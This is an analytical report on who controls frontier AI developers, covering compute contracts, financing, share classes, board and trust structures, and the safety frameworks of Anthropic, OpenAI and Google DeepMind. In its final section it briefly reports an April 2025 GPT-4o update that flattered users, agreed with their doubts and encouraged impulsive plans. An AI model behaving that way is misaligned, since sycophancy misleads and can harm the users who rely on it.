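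The developers have raised large sums themselves, but much less than that. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the news site youraireference.pages.dev (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at a valuation that Fortune (2026) described as near $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reviewed the registration document (S-1) that Anthropic published in October for its stock-market listing, and concluded that the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. In mid-November Anthropic set terms for selling up to $64.35 billion of shares to the public, alongside a separate $26 billion placement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

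The developers can build on such a scale because they promise to pay later. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI compute at face value. OpenAI accounts for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion, compared with $71 billion for Microsoft and $65 billion for Meta. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for these buyers is about 4,000. However, the contracts exaggerate how far OpenAI and Anthropic dominate, because Google and Meta own most of the chips they use and have less need to sign contracts.

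### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

Press reports of Anthropic's spending commitments range from under $300 billion to $900 billion, mostly because they count different things. The smallest figure, about $276 billion, is the minimum Anthropic must pay three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's part of it is about $121 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $45 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

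*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) is the source of the often-quoted $417 billion, which covers Anthropic's future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion covers all of Anthropic's compute commitments. The figures differ mainly because the larger one includes purchase agreements, under which Anthropic buys computing as a service and doesn't lease particular buildings or machines.

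Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $265.6 billion in purchase commitments and $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started on 30 June 2026, and that it signed about $245 billion more after that date. These add up to $832 billion, but some of the measures overlap, so the true total is probably lower. The $417 billion may include some leases from after June, which would explain why it exceeds $321.4 billion.

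In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic reported a still higher total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments due in those first twelve months equal about 87% of Anthropic's $81 billion run rate.

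In December 2025, Amodei said that a company must order compute years before it knows what the compute will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers have made no commitments to match its compute orders and can leave at any time.

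OpenAI has published no comparable filing, so outsiders know less about how binding its contracts are. AIStockWire lists $442 billion of Anthropic's contract value as non-cancellable unless a supplier seriously breaches the agreement or, in Microsoft's case, fails to deliver some of the capacity. It found no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

### Why high fixed costs favour few producers

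Korinek and Vipra, the economists whom Akimitsu cites, have a general explanation for why so few companies make such promises. Korinek summarised it in *Neural Network Effects*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. A developer has to pay for training before it has sold anything, and training costs the same whether the developer has a thousand customers or a billion. Running the finished model is comparatively cheap. The developer with the most customers can therefore have the lowest training cost per customer, and one model can serve many industries at once.

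A rough calculation shows how this limits the number of firms. Suppose frontier developers keep a fraction m of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, the market is worth R a year, and each developer must spend F a year on research and training. The market can then support at most mR/F developers. With a margin of 50%, a market of $200 billion and fixed costs of $30 billion each, it can support three. If fixed costs double, it can support only one, unless the market doubles too. The margin and fixed costs here are invented, but the market and the cost of staying at the frontier are both growing, and the number of firms that can survive depends on which grows faster.

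Korinek and Vipra describe several other forces that could tip the market towards one or two firms. Better models attract more users, who generate data for improving the models. Customers get used to one system and don't want to switch. A leading developer could use its own AI to build its next model faster. Large technology companies may also buy stakes in developers and deny competing developers cloud capacity or data.

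Competition looked fierce in October 2024. By then, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, and prices had dropped so far that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. But such price wars are part of the argument that the market will concentrate. If firms undercut each other until prices are close to running costs, none of them recovers its fixed costs, and those without rich backers have to leave.

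Anthropic's accounts fit the idea of economies of scale. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company's compute and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew enormously. But OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, so running a model is no longer the minor cost it was in the original argument. That weakens the advantage of size somewhat, because every new customer adds real expense. However, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier is much higher than the cost of training one model.

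Early leaders have also had less of an advantage than Korinek and Vipra feared. OpenAI, for example, has lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic. High fixed costs may keep the number of developers small without determining which companies they are.

### What suppliers and investors can make a developer do

The owner of rented compute has some power over the company renting it. The clearest example is Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent from SpaceX all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (about 280,000 H100-equivalents), and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, so Anthropic now depends on a direct competitor. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is more than twice what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.

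The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investor site inter.capital. Colossus 1 alone equals almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, though the fraction will have fallen as Anthropic added more. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace that compute. Compute was scarce when they signed, with Epoch AI noting tight supply and a rise of about 30% in rental prices.

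SpaceX would itself lose $15 billion a year by using this power, and its other tenants might start to worry. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026, and the startup Reflection AI $150 million a month for a smaller number. The three contracts together are worth about $28 billion a year to SpaceX. Anthropic can also end its contract, which makes it one of the company's more flexible commitments. The known terms cover price, quantity and notice, and give SpaceX no say in what Anthropic trains or releases.

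The price Google pays is the clearest sign of SpaceX's leverage. If Google's 110,000 chips equal about 280,000 H100s, as Epoch AI assumes, Google pays about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. In August 2025 the going rate on long contracts was $1.30 to $1.60. Shorter commitments or extra services may explain part of the gap, but a buyer with plenty of alternatives would be unlikely to pay three times as much.

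Amazon's position is different because it is both a supplier and an investor. In April 2026 it promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, $5 billion immediately and the rest tied to milestones, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon also offers a credit facility that becomes available as it delivers compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon therefore gains if Anthropic grows and pays its bills, and has little reason to cut it off. Its earlier $8 billion investment is converting into non-voting shares, which Amazon can't use to outvote management.

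Suppliers also depend on developers. Landlords and chip lessors borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay, and the value of that promise depends on Anthropic's future revenue. A special-purpose company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Oracle's entire $300 billion on AIStockWire's list comes from OpenAI. A supplier in that position can't threaten its customer with much, because its own lenders would be among the first to suffer. As the AI Now Institute argues, the companies that own cloud infrastructure profit from the growth of AI whichever developer wins, so they have less need to choose between developers.

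The commitments still limit what insiders at a developer can do. A chief executive who postpones a model has to keep paying for chips. The company can use those chips for safety research or to serve customers with older models, but it could lose customers during a long delay, just as its bills grow. If Anthropic held back its best model for a year while competitors released theirs, it would need to find another way to cover $70.7 billion. A few executives chose to sign the contracts that create this pressure, and they now have less choice as a result.

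Developers are trying to become less dependent on their suppliers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and OpenAI is reportedly interested in investing in its own compute too. Anthropic also spreads its work over four families of chips so that no single chip maker can halt its work. For now, though, it spends little on its own property and equipment ($482 million in the first half of 2026).

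### Would a bust concentrate the industry further?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could make the AI industry more concentrated by letting dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Brookings, 3 November 2026). For this to happen, weaker companies would have to lose access to funding while stronger ones kept it, and the stronger ones would then have to buy the weaker ones or their assets.

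Shares tied to AI fell sharply in October and November 2026, after borrowing had already become harder. Parekh reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September. Lenders were toughest on Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. West (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, had warned that funding for AI construction was shifting from large technology companies' earnings to complicated and opaque debt.

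That is roughly what the first step of Wheeler's argument predicts. Google had announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Anthropic could still set terms for a very large share sale in November, a few days after one of the worst falls. Companies that depend on loans had a much harder autumn. The squeeze wasn't limited to small companies, since it also hit Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers.

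There is much less evidence for the second step. SpaceX took over xAI and bought the coding company Cursor before share prices fell in the autumn, so those mergers happened in a boom. Falling share prices don't force anyone to sell, and a company with cash in the bank can wait. Parekh still expects the data centres to be built, but more slowly and with more careful financing. So far, share prices have fallen and credit has tightened, but there has not been the bust Wheeler describes.

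A bust might also hit the leading developers hardest, since they have the largest fixed obligations. If Anthropic or OpenAI could no longer pay for computing power, the hyperscalers would lose huge contracts but keep the chips. Google in particular could then be left with its own AI developer, the largest store of compute and one fewer rival. This would be the outcome Wheeler fears, in which the largest technology companies dominate and absorb rivals, including today's two leaders.

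A glut of chips could also help newcomers by making them cheaper to rent. After earlier investment booms, cheap leftover infrastructure spread the benefits widely. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy doubts that this will happen again, and argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that the conditions behind it are missing this time. It sees open-weight models as a possible exception, since people could keep using and improving them even if the companies that funded them failed. Wheeler's case will be much stronger if hyperscalers begin to buy neoclouds' data centres cheaply, or if a developer that can't raise money sells itself to a hyperscaler.

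## Who holds the votes and board seats in each company

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes on general matters, so neither can vote against its management. At most frontier developers, the owners and the people in control are different groups.

Shareholders normally elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, who runs the company. Shareholders also vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's basic legal document, but almost never on products. A person with most of the votes therefore doesn't automatically decide whether to release a model, but can replace the people who do.

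### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Founders who want to sell shares without losing control usually create a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only one share in eleven, about 9.1%, to match the votes of all other shareholders combined.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before its stock-market listing, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Elon Musk, the founder, chairman and chief executive, held 85.1% of the votes before the listing. Selling new shares to the public will have lowered that figure, but the filing leaves the new percentage blank, as it dates from when SpaceX had not yet set a price.

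The exact number makes little difference. To reduce Musk's share of the votes from 85.1% to half, SpaceX would have had to issue new shares with votes equal to about 70% of the existing votes (85.1 / 1.70 ≈ 50). Even then he could keep control of the board by holding most of the Class B votes, because Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the directors.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds about 61% of the company's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. To end his majority by issuing new shares to other people, Meta would have to add votes equal to about 22% of the current total.

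Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, together hold about 53% of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. New votes equal to 6% of the total would end their majority, but Alphabet can also sell shares without votes, which don't weaken the founders' control. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders' 47% would decide the vote. Both men gave up their executive jobs in 2019, so the people with the votes mostly don't run Google's AI development, although Brin later returned to work on its models.

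Founder control of this kind also exists outside AI. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

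### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, has the most complicated arrangement. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
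|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the directors | No |
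| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains from the final prospectus that the general vote fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board and the Trust fills the other four. The founders choose the three because their single share carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote.

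The seven are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no say over the share, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

The seven Anthropic founders' economic stake is much smaller than their vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that a block of 846.8 million shares in the company's Public Benefit Fund is about 5% of the total, which implies nearly 17 billion shares. Each founder would then own about 1.4% of the shares, and the seven together about a tenth. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2% before the listing. Selling more shares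 to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote, unlike Page and Brin's 53%. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, and can keep a say over the controlling share even after giving away 98% of that equity.

Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the share. If no majority forms, the founders' company must divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders do, so ordinary shareholders in effect decide. For example, if 60% of Class A votes favour a candidate, 60% of the founders' votes go to that candidate too. Seven people who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, so a deadlock would need an abstention, a departure that leaves an even number, or a choice among several options.

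The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Dina adds that founders may confidentially name a ranked list of successors, so outsiders can't know in advance who might inherit a say.

After the share lapses, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors each year, which would slow a hostile takeover. As long as the Trust keeps its own share, a buyer could not win a board majority that way.

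The listing shifted power towards the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes an earlier charter under which holders of common stock elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders' share now carries enough votes to decide all three seats.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake would choose most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes a group of experts who would gain this power over time.

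Four of the Trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic went public. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees were new. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

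Trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the mission or weaken the Trust's independence.

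The trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They also have some rights to information. Under the charter that loops examined in October, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain acts, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. That notice would give the trustees time to object through the directors they had elected.

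One way to override the Trust applies to a single designated seat among its four. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, the Trust needs approval from the board's nominating committee to fill that seat or to remove its director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the question.

The founders fill three seats and the Trust freely fills another three. The Trust also fills the seventh unless the committee objects and the employees side with the committee. Anthropic has used an exemption in the Nasdaq rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on that committee, as KSL notes. This is probably what Mowshowitz means in concluding that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. They would also need the committee's support, and they could contest only the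 seventh seat this way.

It is harder to say whether anyone can abolish the Trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the listing, that a supermajority of investors could end it. But loops found no such power in the charter, which required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes to convert the Trust's share into ordinary stock. loops presumed that any power to dissolve the Trust was in its governing agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in particular ways. A Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), also criticizes the undisclosed rules. If Fortune's account still holds, it is unclear who would make up the supermajority, because two of the largest outside investors now hold shares without votes.

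A vacant board seat has also weakened the Trust. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust could have filled the vacancy but had not done so by late October. The vacancy left three directors whom the Trust had elected and three whom it had not. The charter in force in early October gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, his side would therefore have won if the board had split along those lines. If the vote had been on dismissing him, he would presumably have lost the deciding vote because of the conflict, but a tied motion would have failed anyway.

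### OpenAI and its Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and put its commercial business in a subsidiary. In October 2025 it converted that business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation. Microsoft held about 27% at the time of the change, and staff and other investors held the rest.

The Foundation holds a 26% stake, but its control comes from a special class of share that gives it the sole power to elect and remove the company's directors. Microsoft could hold a larger stake and still have no say over who sits on the board. The equivalent at Anthropic would be a Trust that chose all seven directors.

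OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the conversion, since both states oversee its charitable assets, and each set conditions that shaped this structure. A memorandum with California confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director, as Stokel-Walker reports, and gives the Foundation's safety committee the power to halt a release. Delaware required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. It also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who don't sit on the company's board, one of them the chair of the safety committee.

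Delaware asked for that last condition because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to supervise. The tax law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But with so many people on both boards, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

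Two of the Foundation's directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not directors of the company. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the training of models on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before Delaware's deadline. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. As an observer he can learn of a plan early enough to raise it with the Foundation, but he has one vote there and would need the support of several other directors to act. Most of them also sit on the company's board, so they would be reviewing a decision they had already taken part in.

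### Ownership of the Chinese developers

Chinese developers publish less about who controls them, and the best-documented figures are from 2024 and 2025.

DeepSeek is the simplest case. In early 2025, company records suggested that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of it. New investors could have reduced his stake since, but they would have to invest a great deal to bring it below half.

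ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, is also private. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has about a fifth of the shares and reportedly more than half of the votes. Since 2021, a state-backed investor has held 1% of one of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiaries, with the right to name one of that subsidiary's three directors. A 1% stake would not normally come with a board seat.

Alibaba's publicly traded shares carry one vote each, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers with 17 members in 2025, has the right to nominate a majority of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees. If they reject one, the Partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting.

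There is no public record of who holds Moonshot's votes. Alibaba owned about 36% of the company in March 2024, though later funding rounds have probably diluted that share. Alibaba builds its own frontier models, so it owns part of a rival, as Google does with Anthropic.

### Adding up the people

The table shows the number of members in each controlling group and the smallest number who could outvote the rest. For the Trust and the Foundation, it assumes that a simple majority decides. The figure for the Foundation's board is its size in October 2025.

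| Company | Who has control | Basis | People in the group | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% of votes before listing, and elects most directors | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | 1 | 1 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 53% of votes together | 2 | 2 |
| Anthropic (general votes) | Seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes, and elects three directors | 7 | 4 |
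| Anthropic (most directors) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors, one with conditions | 4 | 3 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation's board | Appoints and removes all directors | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% of shares in early 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| ByteDance | Zhang Yiming | Reportedly more than half of votes | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Alibaba Partnership | Nominates most directors | 17 | Unclear |
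| Moonshot | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Across the five American companies, 24 people belong to a group with decisive control, and 16 of them would be enough to exercise it. Adding DeepSeek and ByteDance raises these totals to 26 and 18. Including Alibaba's partners raises the larger total to 43, but their control is weaker because shareholders can reject their nominees.

These small numbers support the claim that few people hold control rights over frontier AI, but the groups differ a lot. Musk and Zuckerberg can each act without anyone else's agreement. At Anthropic and OpenAI, decisive rights belong to bodies that need a majority to act, and at Anthropic two bodies share control of the board.

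The sum leaves out most of the people who make the daily decisions. Google's chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind aren't counted because they hold no controlling stake, yet they have far more to do with the next Gemini model than Page does. Sam Altman is counted only as one of the Foundation's nine directors, which greatly understates his influence. Some of the others counted may have had nothing to do with any model. A trustee, for example, can spend a whole year choosing directors and hear about training runs only after they end.

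It also leaves out people who can interfere without votes, such as suppliers and employees. The 24 can't act as one group, because each set has authority over only one company. A trustee of Anthropic who wanted the whole industry to slow down would have no more formal power over Meta than any other citizen.

### When OpenAI's board used its power

Four people tried to use their formal control over a frontier developer in November 2023. OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

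The board had the right to dismiss Altman. No investor could outvote it, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat. But Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

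People still dispute the motive for the dismissal. Fortune says safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason, while an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety. Either way, the episode tests whether a board can remove a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, but if the review is right, it doesn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

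One conclusion is that formal control matters little. Four directors had the legal power, but about 700 employees and one large investor overrode them. On this reading, anyone predicting what a frontier developer will do should pay less attention to its charter and more to what its staff and financial backers will accept. This is a reason not to focus narrowly on insiders, since few of the 700 employees were insiders.

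A good reply is that the crisis moved power from one small group to another, and the revolt put a single person back in charge. The employees demanded Altman's return, not a vote on OpenAI's models or a share in running the company, and he came back with a board less likely to dismiss him again. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft's offer, arranged by a handful of executives, let them go together without losing their salaries or their access to computing power.

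Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries about the opposite problem, that guardians like these answer to nobody. Fortune compares them to the board of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever left independent and in charge of the brand's social mission when it bought the company in 2000. After the brand decided to stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, seven American states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," Fried said of that board. The two cases are consistent, because Ben & Jerry's directors could defy Unilever only as long as making the ice cream didn't depend on several hundred specialists who could all quit within a week.

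The staff's power came from the circumstances. The dismissal was sudden and public, everyone learned of it on the same day, and employees who held equity were about to sell some of it at a high price. A decision to start a training run or to use a new model internally has none of these features. The same employees might well object to such a decision, but they would need to hear about it first, and they would have much less at stake personally. The revolt also served the staff's own financial interest, so the events of November 2023 don't show whether they would have risked as much to make a chief executive slow down.

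The whole sequence would be nearly impossible at Meta or SpaceX. Zuckerberg and Musk could each vote out directors who dismissed them, so their boards have little reason to try. Formal rights and actual power match most closely where one person holds both. Staff could still leave, but they couldn't force out the owner.

Anthropic's rules give its employees a small part of the power that OpenAI's employees could use only by threatening to destroy their company. Anthropic's staff can settle a dispute over one board seat. But if the Trust wanted to remove Dario Amodei and the other three directors opposed it, it would still need the votes of all four directors it is entitled to elect. It would also risk a walkout, as OpenAI's board did, and the danger would probably be greater because seven founders with a majority of the general vote could lead it.

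OpenAI's Foundation has the same power to dismiss a chief executive that its predecessor had in 2023, and state officials now have conditions they can try to enforce. But the Foundation has much more to lose financially by using that power. At the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, its 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. If a dismissal led the staff to leave, a large part of that value would disappear, along with the grants it could pay for. The risk to one of the largest charitable fortunes in the world gives today's directors a respectable reason to avoid a fight, which the 2023 board did not have.

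## How training, release and delay decisions are made

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the two people with written authority to approve plans for a new model. Frontier safety frameworks set out who makes such decisions, while votes and board seats determine who can replace those people. The frameworks also leave a great deal to judgement, so the record of real decisions matters as much as the rules.

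### Anthropic's rules

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), most decisions are based on a Risk Report. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write up what its models can do, how they behave, which safeguards exist and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and, based on it, what to train or release. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding.

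Jared Kaplan replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are among the seven co-founders who hold just over half of the general vote. If a co-founder still has the job, the two people who make these decisions also help choose three of the directors who oversee them.

Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are very risky for the world, but that its own models add little risk because other developers will build such systems anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, more people get a say, because the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This involves about a dozen people, and two of the Trust's four trustees could block approval if it decides by simple majority. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, presumably including whether the argument played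 a major role.

Outsiders are involved late, if at all. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model is close to automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Trust asks for one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, possibly after the decision, and they can criticise the decision publicly but cannot stop it. For a model used only internally, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that the risks are much higher than before, and the model may be in use during that time. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report and can object or report a breach anonymously, but they have no vote.

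The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

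Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. It will hold back a model that could automate its research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also hold back if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. The first condition will rarely hold while the top developers overtake each other every few weeks. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

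### OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI didn't name the group's members when it published these rules.

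OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, OpenAI won't deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework leaves people to judge what is sufficient.

The Safety and Security Committee is the strongest formal check on OpenAI's leadership. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee that can delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. Altman had left the committee by then, and its members were Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's later agreement with California confirmed that the committee can halt a release. Four people could therefore stop a launch that everyone running the company wanted, or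 three could if a simple majority decides.

The committee is less powerful than that suggests. OpenAI's leadership briefs it on safety tests before major releases, so it relies on the people it might overrule for information. The power Peters describes also covers launches but not training runs or internal deployment.

OpenAI's rules are also changing. In May 2026, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but by August it was preparing a new version. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI changed who assesses its models but not the rules on who decides.

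### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the decision to committees. Staff test models for early signs of a "critical capability level", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If they find such signs, they write a response plan and then a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Under the February 2025 version, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Google's examples of such bodies were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. In September 2025, Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

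Google names the councils but not the people on them, and its framework doesn't settle whether Google's chief executive can overrule them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal specialists | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Internal testers |
| Who recommends | No separate body, but colleagues comment | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the safety case |
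| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | A company council |
| Who can overrule | Board and Trust, which must approve in one situation | Safety and Security Committee, for launches | Not specified |
| What they must judge | Whether benefits justify the risk | Whether safeguards are sufficient | Whether the safety case is adequate |

All three frameworks give the decision to a small group inside the company. They differ mainly in whether anyone outside management has to agree. The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, so many ordinary releases never reach the people listed in the bottom half of the table.

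### GPT-4o: the testers who were right

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A week later, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what had gone wrong.

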